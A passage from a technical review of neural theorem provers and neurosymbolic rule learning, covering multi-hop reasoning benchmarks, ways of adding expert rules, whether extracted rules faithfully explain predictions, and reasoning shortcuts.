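| EpiGNN | 99% | 98% | No |
| Edge Transformer | 99% | 92% | No |
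| NBFNet | 83% | 53% | No |

The comparison with the conditional provers is slightly inexact because Minervini and colleagues describe nine types of relation, not distinguished by gender, while Lu and colleagues count 22.

EpiGNN matches the rule learners, so a system does not need readable rules to handle long chains. It does seem to need to combine relations the same way at every step. When Khalid and Schockaert let EpiGNN's vectors take any values, so that they no longer represented probabilities, its accuracy on ten-step puzzles fell to 30%. NBFNet, which led the link prediction benchmarks, has no such constraint. The graph version of CLUTRR is now nearly solved. A learned module in *Attention at Absolute Zero* solves every puzzle with five to ten relations.

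### When correct rules are not enough

GraphLog is a harder collection of artificial worlds, each with its own rules and some data that contradict them. Lu and colleagues used its generator to make a world with chains of up to 15 steps and only 1,000 training graphs. R5 recovered every true rule but answered 57.5% of the questions correctly. The conditional prover recovered 75% of the rules and answered 19% of the questions correctly.

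One reason is that R5 could not reach any known relation for 26% of the questions. Another is the choice of what to merge. In a different GraphLog world, R5 still found all the rules after Lu and colleagues removed the network that makes this choice, but its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 50.2%. Some GraphLog answers also don't follow from their world's rules, so even perfect reasoning would miss them.

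### Where language models stand

*Reason Popper-ly* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on CLUTRR in July 2026. Sonnet, which wrote out its reasoning once for each puzzle, solved 87% of the puzzles in the shortest of four length ranges and 57% in the longest, which covers eight to ten steps. More advanced models now exist and may do better. *PBEBench* (2025) found that open reasoning models beat other open models on CLUTRR by a fairly small margin. Two of the reasoning models got worse at the highest reasoning setting, mainly because they failed to finish more often.

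Outside family relations, accuracy can fall more slowly as chains get longer. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, without special training, on questions from a neuroscience knowledge graph. The model answered 86.9% correctly at three hops and 82.2% at five, which fits an error rate of about 2.8% for each extra hop. If that rate held, accuracy at ten hops would be about 71%. A stored rule, by contrast, gives the same result every time a program applies it.

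Models do much better at multi-hop reasoning when they write out their steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with reasoning switched off. In one test, the prompt gave the necessary facts, using invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains. All the models got at least 94% right up to three hops, but at six hops Kimi fell to 29% and the other two to chance. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they got only 37–64% right at two hops, even though they knew each fact separately.

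### Uncertain rules and several paths

CLUTRR treats its rules as certain, even when real families are more complicated. In one of R5's published deductions, Elizabeth is the aunt of Carmelita's granddaughter Brandi, so R5 concludes that Elizabeth is Carmelita's daughter. But Brandi is the child of Carmelita's daughter Martha, so Elizabeth could instead be a sister of Brandi's father. The benchmark still counts the inference as correct, so a careful language model might lose marks for treating it as uncertain. The benchmark's rules also sometimes conflict. The module in *Attention at Absolute Zero* misses only nine puzzles, all short ones for which the rules give two different answers.

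In spatial reasoning, a single path between two regions can leave several possible relations. Suppose region A touches B from outside, and B partly overlaps C. Then A and C may be apart, touch or partly overlap, or A may lie inside C. If another region, D, lies inside A and partly overlaps C, this second path leaves two possibilities: A and C partly overlap, or C lies inside A. Partial overlap is the only relation that fits both paths.

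Khalid and Schockaert built a benchmark of problems that can require combining information from several paths. R5 and NCRL cannot solve these problems in general because they base each answer on a single path. Conditional provers cannot express that exactly one of the possible relations must hold. R5 and the conditional prover also took more than 30 minutes on problems with five or more steps. After training on paths of up to four steps, EpiGNN still correctly answered 80% of problems with three paths of nine steps each.

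Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, gave the same kind of problem to OpenAI's o3-mini and included the rules for combining relations in the prompt. With path length fixed at nine steps, the model's score fell from 90% with one path to 48% with two and 30% with three. Guessing would score 12.5%.

That model dates from early 2025, but newer models still had trouble combining uncertain relations in 2026. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) tested 32 language models on spatial and temporal relations, including questions about which relations can follow from just two others. All did better than guessing, but none was consistently right.

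### Facts that lie off the path

Sometimes the fact needed to answer a question is not on any path between the two things the question asks about. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example similar to this one. John is Mary's child, lives in Rome and goes to school with Eve, and the question is whether Mary lives in Rome. In the paper's benchmark, NoRA, schoolmates are always minors, and minors live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome too. No path from Mary to Rome runs through Eve, but without the fact that she and John are schoolmates, John could be an adult living alone.

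NoRA's training problems contain at most two of these off-path facts. An Edge Transformer scored 80% on new problems of the same kind, but at most 11% on problems with three or more off-path facts. Das and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 problems and all the rules. It was almost perfect when every relevant fact lay on a path, but when three facts were off the path, it solved none of the problems that needed seven inference steps. Since o3 is also a 2025 model, this result does not show what current models can do.

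Das and colleagues left out R5 and NCRL because these methods only follow paths, and left out conditional provers because they are too slow for the number of rules in NoRA. As a result, the effect of having many relations is also largely untested. CLUTRR has about 20 relations and the GraphLog worlds have 11 to 17, compared with 237 in FB15k-237. According to Khalid and Schockaert, NCRL is the only one of the three rule learners that scales to a graph like FB15k-237.

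EpiGNN also works on larger graphs. On the splits with new constants, it ranked the correct answer in the top ten for 94% of FB15k-237 questions, slightly more than NBFNet, and for 87% of WN18RR questions, somewhat fewer than NBFNet. But those questions need chains no longer than the ones in training. None of these experiments combines hundreds of predicates with longer chains than the model was trained on.

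## How easily can existing knowledge be added?

People supplied the rules in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing blood infections, used backward chaining over several hundred rules that its builders had worked out with specialists. Typing in a rule was quick, but getting it from a specialist, who might never have put that knowledge into words, was usually slow and expensive. Researchers came to call this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

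Neural theorem provers (NTPs) can learn many rules from data, so experts would have to supply only what the data don't show. Rocktäschel and Riedel promised that adding this knowledge would be easy, but in their experiments they gave the prover only rule templates, not complete rules.

### Three ways to add a rule

Take this rule, which comes from a Freebase benchmark described below:

`speaks(X, Y) :- nationality(X, Z), officialLanguage(Z, Y)`

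Suppose the knowledge base records that Anna is Swiss and that German is an official language of Switzerland.

The most direct way is to add the rule to the knowledge base as a clause. An NTP then proves that Anna speaks German with a score of 1, because every symbol in the proof matches itself. The rule always applies at test time as long as both conditions are stored facts and the prover doesn't prune the rule. Training cannot weaken it. However, a clause can only add conclusions, so it cannot express that something is impossible, such as one person having two birthplaces.

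One can also turn the rule into a penalty during training. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* describes the choice between logic as rules and logic as constraints as one of the most fundamental divisions in the field. Minervini, Demeester and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Sets for Regularising Neural Link Predictors*, used penalties to add rules to embedding models such as ComplEx. Their penalty for one rule is

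max(0, score of the body − score of the head)

where the score of the body is the lowest score among its conditions. If ComplEx gives 4 to Anna being Swiss, 3 to German being official there and 1 to Anna speaking German, the penalty is 3 − 1 = 2. It would be 0 if the conclusion scored at least 3. Training minimizes the usual loss on the facts plus α times this penalty, where the user sets α.

Computing the penalty for every ground version of a rule would be slow. Logic Tensor Networks, which also train a network to satisfy rules, need this full grounding, according to Rocktäschel and Riedel. Minervini and colleagues avoid it by searching for three invented vectors, one each for X, Y and Z, that violate the rule as much as possible. Training then adjusts the predicates' vectors to reduce the violation, and the amount of computation does not depend on the number of constants.

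After training, the rule is gone. ComplEx scores `speaks(Anna, German)` from its three vectors as before, so the rule holds only to the extent that training succeeded. Some rules with a single condition are an exception, for example `contains(X, Y) :- capital(X, Y)`. In DistMult, the simpler relative of ComplEx, a fact's score is the sum of the products of the three vectors' entries. If all the entries for constants lie between 0 and 1, the worst possible violation is

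Σₖ max(0, *capital*ₖ − *contains*ₖ)

With the vectors (0.5, 0.2) for capital and (0.4, 0.6) for contains, this is 0.1. If training brings it down to 0, no pair of constants can score higher for capital than for contains. Minervini and colleagues derived such formulas only for rules with one condition.

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) bases its penalty on probability instead. The semantic loss is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. This probability is a weighted model count. Suppose a network gives probability 0.9 to Anna being Swiss, 1 to German being official and 0.4 to Anna speaking German. The rule fails only if both conditions are true and the conclusion is false, which has probability 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.54. The loss is −log 0.46, or about 0.78. Training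 can reduce it by raising the probability that Anna speaks German, but also by lowering the probability that she is Swiss.

Xu and colleagues tested this loss on constraints chosen to be hard to learn. A small network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were connected paths between the right points from 7% to 70%. In a test on ranking types of sushi, the share of outputs that formed a valid ranking rose from 3% to 55%. With the loss, 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke a rule that the researchers had supplied.

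The third way is to give the system a template such as `#1(X, Y) :- #2(X, Z), #3(Z, Y)`. This is useful when someone expects relations to form chains but doesn't know which ones. Training isn't guaranteed to find the language rule, because every other two-step chain also fits the template.

### What 47 supplied rules changed

The language rule comes from FB122, an extract from Freebase about people, places and sports. Shu Guo's group released FB122 in 2016 with 9,738 constants, 122 predicates, 91,638 training facts and 47 rules. Of the test facts, 6,186 follow from the rules and 5,057 do not. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the correct answer ranked in the top three. The models given rules used the adversarial penalty, while the greedy NTP, which prunes its proof search, had to learn its own rules.

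| System | Supplied rules | Facts that follow from the rules | Other facts | All test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | No | 92.3 | 36.0 | 67.4 |
| DistMult | Yes | 98.0 | 36.3 | 70.7 |
| ComplEx | No | 91.4 | 37.0 | 67.3 |
| ComplEx | Yes | 99.2 | 37.3 | 71.7 |
| Greedy NTP | No | 98.2 | 33.7 | 69.2 |

On facts that follow from the rules, ComplEx's misses fell from 8.6% to 0.8%. On the other facts, it gained 0.3 points. There is little sign that the rules helped with questions they don't cover, although a better vector for nationality could have done so. A logic engine with the 47 rules could derive all the facts that improved (and perhaps some false ones too), so these are the facts that least require a neural network.

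The greedy NTP reached 98.2% without the rules, so the training data must already have contained most of what the rules express. *Logic Rules Powered Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) reports that Guo's group selected the rules by hand during rule mining, which searches the knowledge base itself for patterns, and this helps to explain the overlap. FB122 is therefore a poor test of what an expert could add.

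Some rules the greedy NTP learned are sensible, such as the rule that a place has the same time zone as the larger place containing it. But it also learned a rule that anything in the same area as a place is an airport near it. An expert would reject that rule at once, so a person may be more useful for checking learned rules than for writing new ones.

An artificial test in the 2017 paper by Minervini and colleagues comes closer to adding new knowledge. They generated 135 random facts about 30 constants, with no trace of the rules, and then supplied ten rules of one type at a time. The test facts all followed from the rules, and each had one false counterpart, so random guessing would score about 50. These are ComplEx's AUC-PR scores:

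| Type of rule | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| `r(Y, X) :- r(X, Y)` | 45.0 | 90.6 |
| `s(X, Y) :- r(X, Y)` | 60.8 | 85.8 |
| `s(Y, X) :- r(X, Y)` | 54.7 | 87.5 |
| `r(X, Z) :- r(X, Y), r(Y, Z)` | 40.9 | 54.8 |
| `t(X, Z) :- r(X, Y), s(Y, Z)` | 39.1 | 40.3 |

The penalty works well for rules with one condition. For rules that chain different predicates, such as the ones about languages and grandfathers, ComplEx did no better than guessing. The models were not tuned for this test, so better results may be possible. But a prover that has such a rule as a clause can derive the conclusions directly, without training. This is a strong reason to prefer clauses to penalties for multi-hop rules that the data don't support.

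The penalty brought no significant improvement on WN18, the WordNet benchmark, probably because its training set is large enough for a model to learn the rules from the data. Minervini and colleagues then removed 80% of the training facts for the predicates in the rules' conclusions. Even so, the rules raised ComplEx's mean reciprocal rank only from 0.356 to 0.366.

### Knowledge in text

Much of what people know exists only as text. The greedy NTPs of Minervini and colleagues can use a sentence without translating it into an existing predicate. The system splits "United Kingdom borders with Ireland" into two constants, which are the names, and a new predicate, "[first] borders with [second]". It embeds this pattern by averaging the vectors of its words, so soft unification can match it with neighborOf. Averaging ignores word order, so "[first] is a parent of [second]" and "[second] is a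 parent of [first]" get the same embedding.

To test this, the team replaced some of the training facts in Countries with sentences that people had written. Averaging word vectors consistently gave better rankings than treating each pattern as an unrelated symbol, especially when sentences had replaced many of the facts. The prover also learned rules made of text, such as

`locatedIn(X, Y) :- "X is a neighboring state to Z"(X, Z), "Z is located in Y"(Z, Y)`

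Countries has only two predicates and its sentences were written for the experiment, so real documents are a much harder test. *NLProlog* (Weber, Minervini and colleagues, 2019) tests a system of the same name on real documents. The system finds the names in a text and creates a fact for every pair in the same sentence, using the whole sentence as the predicate. A sentence that mentions Socrates, his father and Athens gives three facts. A pretrained sentence encoder turns each predicate into a vector, and a Prolog-style prover matches the vectors by similarity, which Weber and colleagues call weak unification.

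The similarity is (1 + cosine)/2, where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The prover ignores matches below 0.5. This threshold excludes little, since even vectors at right angles reach 0.5. But once the prover finds a proof with a score of, say, 0.8, it raises the threshold to 0.8 for the rest of that search. A proof's score cannot rise as the proof grows, so this pruning never discards the best proof, provided its score is at least 0.5.

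NLProlog needed only six rule templates, two copies each of three shapes: one condition, one reversed condition and a chain of two conditions. Weber and colleagues tested it on MedHop, where the task is to work out from research texts which drugs interact, and on four types of question from WikiHop, which uses Wikipedia articles. Both often require a system to combine several documents. The baselines were BiDAF and FastQA, two neural networks that pick an answer from a text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the development data, with the best version of either baseline in the first row.

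| System | MedHop | Publisher | Developer | Country | Record label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 52.6 | 75.9 | 69.0 | 66.5 | 78.1 |
| NLProlog | 65.8 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
| NLProlog without rules | 64.3 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| NLProlog without trained name vectors | 37.1 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 72.2 | 64.7 |

NLProlog scored highest on four of the five tasks and tied on the other. Some of these tests are very small. The publisher task has 54 questions, and NLProlog's lead there is four questions. On MedHop's hidden test set, NLProlog's accuracy was 29.3%, about 6 points above the published result for FastQA and 18.5 points below the one for BiDAF. Weber and colleagues could not determine why accuracy dropped so far, because they had no access to the test questions.

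The rules contributed little. Removing them lowered scores by at most 4.6 points and made no difference on two tasks, while removing the trained adjustment to the name vectors lowered scores by up to 29 points. NLProlog often reached an answer by matching one name with another instead of chaining facts. For instance, it proved that a concert hall in Saint Petersburg is in Russia by treating the hall as Saint Petersburg itself. This shortcut also caused errors. Weber and colleagues examined 55 questions that a baseline had answered correctly and NLProlog had not. In 49% of them, NLProlog had matched the wrong names, for example by choosing a record label from the artist's home country. In another 22%, it had found the right names in a sentence that did not express the relevant relation.

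### When a supplied rule is wrong

Every added clause gives the prover more to search, because soft unification makes it try a rule about languages even on questions about sports teams. Adding knowledge as a penalty instead creates extra work only during training.

Soft unification can also apply a correct rule to predicates for which it doesn't hold. Suppose the knowledge base has a second predicate, motherTongue, whose similarity to speaks is 0.9 because the two hold for many of the same pairs. German, French and Italian are all official languages of Switzerland, so the prover would give each a score of 0.9 as Anna's mother tongue, although she probably has only one. Rocktäschel and Riedel present the reuse of one handwritten rule for similar predicates as an advantage, and it is one for grandpaOf and grandfatherOf. But whoever writes the rule cannot easily tell in advance which other predicates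 it will affect.

The language rule is incorrect even for the predicate it names, since many Swiss people do not speak all three languages. If the rule is added as a clause, it still gives each language a score of 1, which no amount of training data can lower. If it is added as a penalty, a moderate α lets the facts outweigh it. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Iterative Guidance from Soft Rules*, also point out that hard rules, which allow no exceptions, usually take extensive manual effort to create or check, and propose using soft rules instead.

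*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) compares hard and soft rules in networks that learn to recognize the contents of images from the final answer alone. One example is the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. A hard version removes that combination, while a soft version multiplies its weight by a factor such as 0.37 and leaves it possible. If someone adds the mistaken rule that one of the two lights must always be on, a hard version gives probability 0 to any answer that requires both lights to be off, whatever the image shows. The gradient then vanishes, so training cannot repair the mistake.

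Song and Hoehndorf proved that soft rules avoid this sudden failure. If errors in the rules change the total penalty of any combination by at most ε, its log probability under the rules changes by at most 2βε, where β is the overall strength of the rules. In one of their experiments, the supplied rules did not hold for all the data. The network's F1 score for recognizing individual digits (where 1 is perfect) was 0.52 with hard rules, 0.78 with soft rules, and 0.78 for a similar system without those rules, though the last two results varied widely between runs. All three systems gave the right final answer more than 99.9% of the time, so task accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

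A soft rule can still mislead a system if the rule is false. Song and Hoehndorf found that recognition declined gradually when they deleted rules at random, but this only simulates missing knowledge. When they added one rule designed to favour a wrong reading of the digits, the system shifted towards that reading as the rule's weight increased. They call this the main weakness of their method, which cannot learn which rules to trust.

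Their experiments on adding two digits also show that the content of a rule matters more than the number of rules. A rule about the order of the two digits, which the sum does not reveal, raised the recognition score from 0.26 to 0.50. Without it, the remaining rules did about as well as no rules at all (0.22). *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) introduces a generator of artificial tasks to measure more systematically how well learning methods handle richer knowledge. Its constraints can always be satisfied, so it does not test what happens when rules contradict each other.

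An incomplete set of rules can also lead the neural part of a system to extract false facts. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from the CLUTRR family puzzles, in which the supplied rules were too limited to derive the right answer from the true facts of one story. Scallop, which trains a network through such rules, still answered correctly. Its network had extracted the false fact that Benjamin is Timothy's son, and the rules produced the right answer from that.

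## Do the rules a model shows explain its predictions?

A printed rule explains a prediction only if a person can read it, it is true of the subject, and the model used it to reach that prediction. Papers on neural theorem provers (NTPs) and their successors usually support the promise of interpretability by printing a few learned rules, which shows only that people can read them. Minervini and colleagues list this rule among those that greedy NTPs learned on Countries:

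`neighborOf(X, Y) :- neighborOf(X, Z), locatedIn(Z, Y)`

By this rule, France borders Europe because it borders Germany and Germany is located in Europe. The rule is clearly false, but it is harder to tell whether the prover relied on it. The test questions are only about where countries are located, so a rule about borders should make no difference. However, the rule differs from the correct one for task S2 only in its conclusion, which should be locatedIn instead of neighborOf. This may be a misprint. Or the vector for the conclusion's predicate may have been between the two predicates, slightly closer to neighborOf, and soft unification may have let the prover apply the rule to questions about location. In that case, the prover reasoned sensibly and the false rule appeared only when the vectors were translated into symbols.

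### Do the explanations make sense to people?

Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, asked people to judge explanations on a large scale, focusing mainly on systems that answer a question by following a path through a knowledge graph from one constant to the next and offer that path as the explanation. One such system correctly answered that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes. Its path ran through cities where people were born or died, which have nothing to do with how he died. It led to the right answer because most people die of natural causes.

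The researchers built a graph called WD15K, with 15,817 constants and 182 predicates. For every test fact, they collected all paths of up to three hops between its two constants, about 16 million in total. Replacing the constants with variables reduced these to 96,019 rules. They then took up to ten real examples of each of the 15,458 most promising rules, and ten annotators marked each example as reasonable (1 point), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). One rule that scored 0 predicts that anyone married to a film's producer is a member of its cast. It correctly predicts that Rani Mukherjee, who is married to the producer Aditya Chopra, is in the cast of *Veer-Zaara*, but the marriage is not a reasonable explanation for her being in it.

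A system's overall score is the share of test facts for which it finds any path, multiplied by the average score of its best paths. Lv and colleagues found that more than 60% of the paths they labelled were unreasonable. The best path-walking system scored 51.7% below the benchmark's upper limit. AnyBURL, the symbolic rule miner, was more accurate and interpretable than the path-walking systems.

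The comparison might favour AnyBURL slightly, because the researchers used AnyBURL to choose which rules people would judge. Every rule AnyBURL hadn't found got the same low score of 0.069, the average of a sample. But those rules account for only about 5% of the paths, so they can't explain much of the gap.

The path-walking systems did follow the paths they displayed, so the problem with their explanations was that they didn't make sense, not that they were generated after the prediction. The benchmark measures whether annotators accept a reason, not whether seeing one helps a person notice a wrong answer or how a proof's length affects the reader. Lv and colleagues stopped at three hops partly because they expected longer paths to be harder to interpret, but they didn't test this.

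### Planting a rule and looking for it

Nobody has a complete list of the true rules behind a real knowledge base, so it's hard to check how many a prover has found. Michiel de Jong and Fei Sha avoided this problem in *Neural Theorem Provers Do Not Learn Rules Without Exploration* by making artificial data with a planted rule.

Their basic setup has five predicates. Predicates that apply to single constants hold at random for half of them, and predicates that link two constants hold at random for a quarter of the pairs. The researchers then plant a rule, for example that one predicate always holds where two others do. They give the NTP three copies of the correct template, train it, and decode the rules it has learned. They do this 50 times, with new random data each time. Recall is the share of planted rules that appear among the decoded ones.

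The NTP recovered 48% of one-condition rules about single constants and 58% of those about pairs. With two conditions, recall fell to 4% and 2%, and with three conditions it was 2%. Random guessing would do about as well on two-condition rules. There are 5³ = 125 ways to fill a two-condition template, and one or two of them match the planted rule, depending on whether the order of the conditions counts. Three random guesses would find it 2–5% of the time.

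The NTP's predictions gave little sign of this failure. De Jong and Sha tested the NTP on facts that follow from the planted rule and measured ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a true fact gets a higher score than a false one (0.5 for guessing). The NTP scored 0.81 and 0.89 with two-condition rules, even though it had almost never learned the rule.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the planted rule is

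`mayVote(X) :- adult(X), citizen(X)`

and the prover has to prove that Emily may vote, knowing that she is an adult and a citizen. It can use a rule, or it can match mayVote directly with citizen because their vectors are fairly close. The rule's vectors start at random, so the direct match will often have the higher score. Only the best proof gets a gradient, so training moves mayVote and citizen even closer together and leaves the rule as it was. The direct match then wins by more the next time. It wrongly gives the vote to children who are citizens, but it is right about every real voter, and so it does much better than chance.

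De Jong and Sha tested this explanation by changing the starting vectors. When they halved the distance between the most promising rule and the correct predicates before training, recall for two-condition rules rose from 0 to 0.90. Across runs with one-condition rules, the final scores of the rule and the direct match had a correlation of −0.85, so when one was higher, the other was usually lower. Increasing the data from 50 to 800 constants raised recall for two-condition rules from 0 to only 0.02. Using fifty copies of the template instead of three raised it to only 0.06 and added many false rules.

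Their remedy is to train on several proofs at once. They sort proofs by type, such as a direct match with a fact or the use of a rule, and add up the losses for the two best proofs of each type. The rule's vectors then get a gradient even when a direct match scores higher.

| Planted rule | Recall, before → after | ROC-AUC, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One condition, single constants | 0.48 → 1.00 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
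| One condition, pairs | 0.58 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| Two conditions, single constants | 0.04 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.96 |
| Two conditions, pairs | 0.02 → 0.92 | 0.89 → 0.98 |
| Three conditions, single constants | 0.02 → 0.64 | 0.81 → 0.96 |

The three-condition result required training on the best three proofs of each type; using two gave a recall of only 0.38. The remedy depends both on using several proofs and on choosing them separately for each type. Training on the two best proofs regardless of type, or on only the best proof of each type, never raised recall for two conditions above 0.16. Rocktäschel and Riedel's K-max shortcut, which prunes partial proofs, made almost no difference to these results.

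Even the improved prover missed most of the planted rules when the data was more complex or noisy. When the researchers planted two rules with two conditions each, it found 47% of them. When a planted rule held only 70% of the time, recall was 0.34. Real knowledge bases contain many rules, and most have exceptions. The planted rules are also simpler than multi-hop rules, because all their conditions concern the same constant or pair. De Jong and Sha used the plain NTP, so we don't know how many rules NTP-lambda, which trains alongside ComplEx, would have found. But their experiment does show that accurate predictions are weak evidence that a prover has learned the right rule.

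### Do extracted rules match the model?

An NTP takes its score for an answer from a single proof, and that proof accounts for the score if the similarity of each match is included. The printed rules are less exact because they show the nearest predicate instead of each learned vector. Neural LP and DRUM are harder to explain because they sum the contributions of many chains but print only those with the highest confidence. The two students who judged these rules for Sadeghian and colleagues checked only whether the rules were correct and did not compare them with the models' predictions.

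Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, compared the rules Neural LP shows with its predictions. They call a set of rules sound if the model predicts everything the rules derive, complete if the rules derive everything the model predicts, and faithful if both hold for all data. They proved that some Neural LP models have no faithful set of ordinary rules.

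Here is their counterexample with names added. A model has learned one rule for suggesting acquaintances, with a confidence of 0.5:

`mayKnow(X, Y) :- friendOf(X, Z), friendOf(Z, Y)`

The model predicts a fact only if its score is above 0.75. Ann is a friend of Bob, and Bob is a friend of Dan. This path gives `mayKnow(Ann, Dan)` a score of 0.5, so the model doesn't predict it. If Ann is also a friend of Carol, who is a friend of Dan, Neural LP adds the scores of the two paths. The total is 1, so the model predicts that Ann may know Dan.

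Rule extraction keeps only the rules whose confidence is above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.75 removes this rule, leaving nothing to explain the prediction. A threshold of 0.4 keeps it, but the rule also applies to people with only one friend in common, for whom the model predicts nothing.

No other set of ordinary rules can do better, because the model counts paths and an ordinary rule can only check whether a path exists. Suppose some set of rules did derive `mayKnow(Ann, Dan)` when Ann and Dan have two shared friends, Bob and Carol. If we change Carol's name to Bob everywhere in the data, the rules still derive the fact, because they don't mention Carol and two variables may stand for the same person. But the data now contain only one shared friend, so the model makes no prediction. (If the rules did mention Carol, we could use a name they don't mention, because a finite set of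 rules can't mention every possible name.)

In practice, the extracted rules usually missed most of the model's predictions. Tena Cucala and colleagues set the extraction threshold equal to the prediction threshold, which guarantees sound rules. On extracts from FB15k-237 and NELL-995, the rules often derived less than 3% of the facts that the model predicted. On extracts from WN18RR, they typically derived 5% to 30%. This is unsurprising because a rule's confidence in these models is a product of seven weights, and if each weight is 0.5, the product is about 0.008. Most predictions must have come from adding up many weak chains, none of them strong enough to be extracted as a rule.

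Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, found the same problem in DRUM, where the extracted rules covered less than 7% of the predictions. In one of their examples, DRUM predicts flu only for people who have been in contact with at least two flu patients. A rule can express this if it may also state that two variables stand for different people:

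`diagnose(X, Y) :- contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y), contact(X, W), diagnose(W, Y), Z ≠ W`

With this extension, Wang and colleagues can in principle extract a faithful set of rules from any DRUM model. But the time needed grows exponentially, and so can the number of rules. The rules also get long. If a prediction needed ten such contacts, the rule would have twenty conditions plus a requirement that all ten people be different. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may be hard to interpret, so an exact explanation can be less readable. They also offer a faster method that explains every prediction on one fixed dataset. This method took less than three minutes on each benchmark.

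GLIDR, which learns the shape of its rules, has a related difficulty because each slot in a rule holds a weighted mix of predicates. *GLIDR* compares several ways of turning these mixes into readable rules and finds that none works best for every rule. The extracted rule for "niece" fell between two sensible rules, one relating a niece to her uncle and the other to her aunt.

### Models restricted to what their rules can express

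Another approach is to restrict the model to computations that its rules can describe. Tena Cucala and colleagues replaced the sums in Neural LP with maximums, so that ten paths count for no more than the best one. The extracted rules are then provably faithful, and the new model performed about as well as the original at predicting facts.

Wang and colleagues made two restricted versions of DRUM. SMDRUM no longer counts paths of the same kind but can still require several different paths, for example that a person has a fever and has been in contact with a flu patient. MMDRUM takes only the best path, which makes it easy to extract a faithful set of rules. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, out of 100. The first three columns are averages over the four extracts from each knowledge graph.

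| System | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 | WN18RR | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural LP | 51 | 58 | 23 | 94 |
| DRUM | 54 | 74 | 67 | 89 |
| SMDRUM | 53 | 73 | 61 | 90 |
| MMDRUM | 53 | 61 | 57 | 93 |

MMDRUM is only slightly behind DRUM on FB15k-237 and does better on Family, but it is 10 points behind on WN18RR. Counting paths seems to help DRUM on WN18RR by preventing false predictions. On one of the four extracts, 99% of DRUM's positive predictions were right, compared with 37% of MMDRUM's, though both found a similar share of the true facts. The gap on NELL-995 comes almost entirely from one extract.

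SMDRUM also learned rules that are correct but needlessly complicated. Under one, X is Y's nephew if X is the brother of Y's nephew and also the brother of someone whose aunt is Y. The second condition only excludes cases where Y is an uncle. Wang and colleagues take such rules as a sign of overfitting, the model's adaptation to accidents in the training data.

*Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning* (Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki et al., 2026) restricts two systems that combine embeddings with ground rules, SBR and DCR. In the original systems, learned vectors can influence the result at many points. In I-SBR, the new version of SBR, the embedding model ComplEx gives each possible fact a starting score, and after that only rules change the scores. I-SBR combines the scores of a rule's conditions using a function that acts like "and", then gives each conclusion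 the highest score from any rule. One can therefore trace a score back through a single tree of rules and facts. For example, the United States is in the Americas because it borders Canada, which is in North America, which is in the Americas.

| Dataset | ComplEx MRR | I-SBR MRR | Share of questions with the same top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries S2 | 0.976 | 0.969 | 94% |
| Countries S3 | 0.866 | 0.983 | 80% |
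| Family | 0.787 | 0.764 | 65% |
| WN18RR | 0.384 | 0.382 | 37% |

The last column shows coherence, which the researchers use to measure the quality of explanations. I-SBR gives its own answers and is not meant to explain ComplEx's, so coherence is not a useful measure of its explanations. The two systems disagree more on Countries S3 than on S2, but I-SBR is much more accurate than ComplEx on S3, so low coherence is not a defect.

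I-SBR's weakness is coverage. On Family, it ranks the correct answer first for 76% of the questions, compared with 65% for ComplEx. But it also ranks the correct answer in the top ten for only 76%, while ComplEx does so for 95%. Apparently I-SBR can't rank an answer well unless its rules prove it. When the researchers restricted the data to questions whose answers the rules can prove, its MRR rose to 1.0 on Family and 0.931 on WN18RR.

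The proofs still begin with ComplEx scores, which have no readable explanation. A proof can also record the calculation exactly and still contain a bad rule. In one published proof, person 1352 is the husband of person 1220 because he is the father of her son. The rule is usually right, but not all parents are married.

Some embedding models can also support exact rules. *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs* (2024) introduces ReshufflE, a model in which ordering constraints between vector entries determine which rules hold. ReshufflE can faithfully capture a much larger class of rule sets than earlier models that represented predicates as regions of space.

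### Reasoning shortcuts

So far the symbols have had fixed meanings, because people entered facts such as `fatherOf(Abe, Homer)` themselves. Systems such as DeepProbLog also have to learn which symbols apply to an image, usually from training data labelled only with the final answer. Such a system can get nearly every answer right while its symbols mean something other than their names suggest. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) call this a reasoning shortcut and analyse it in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*.

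The example in Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, is a self-driving car with one rule, which is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A neural network looks at the camera image and decides which of the two symbols apply. The training data show only whether the car should stop. These three networks all make perfect decisions:

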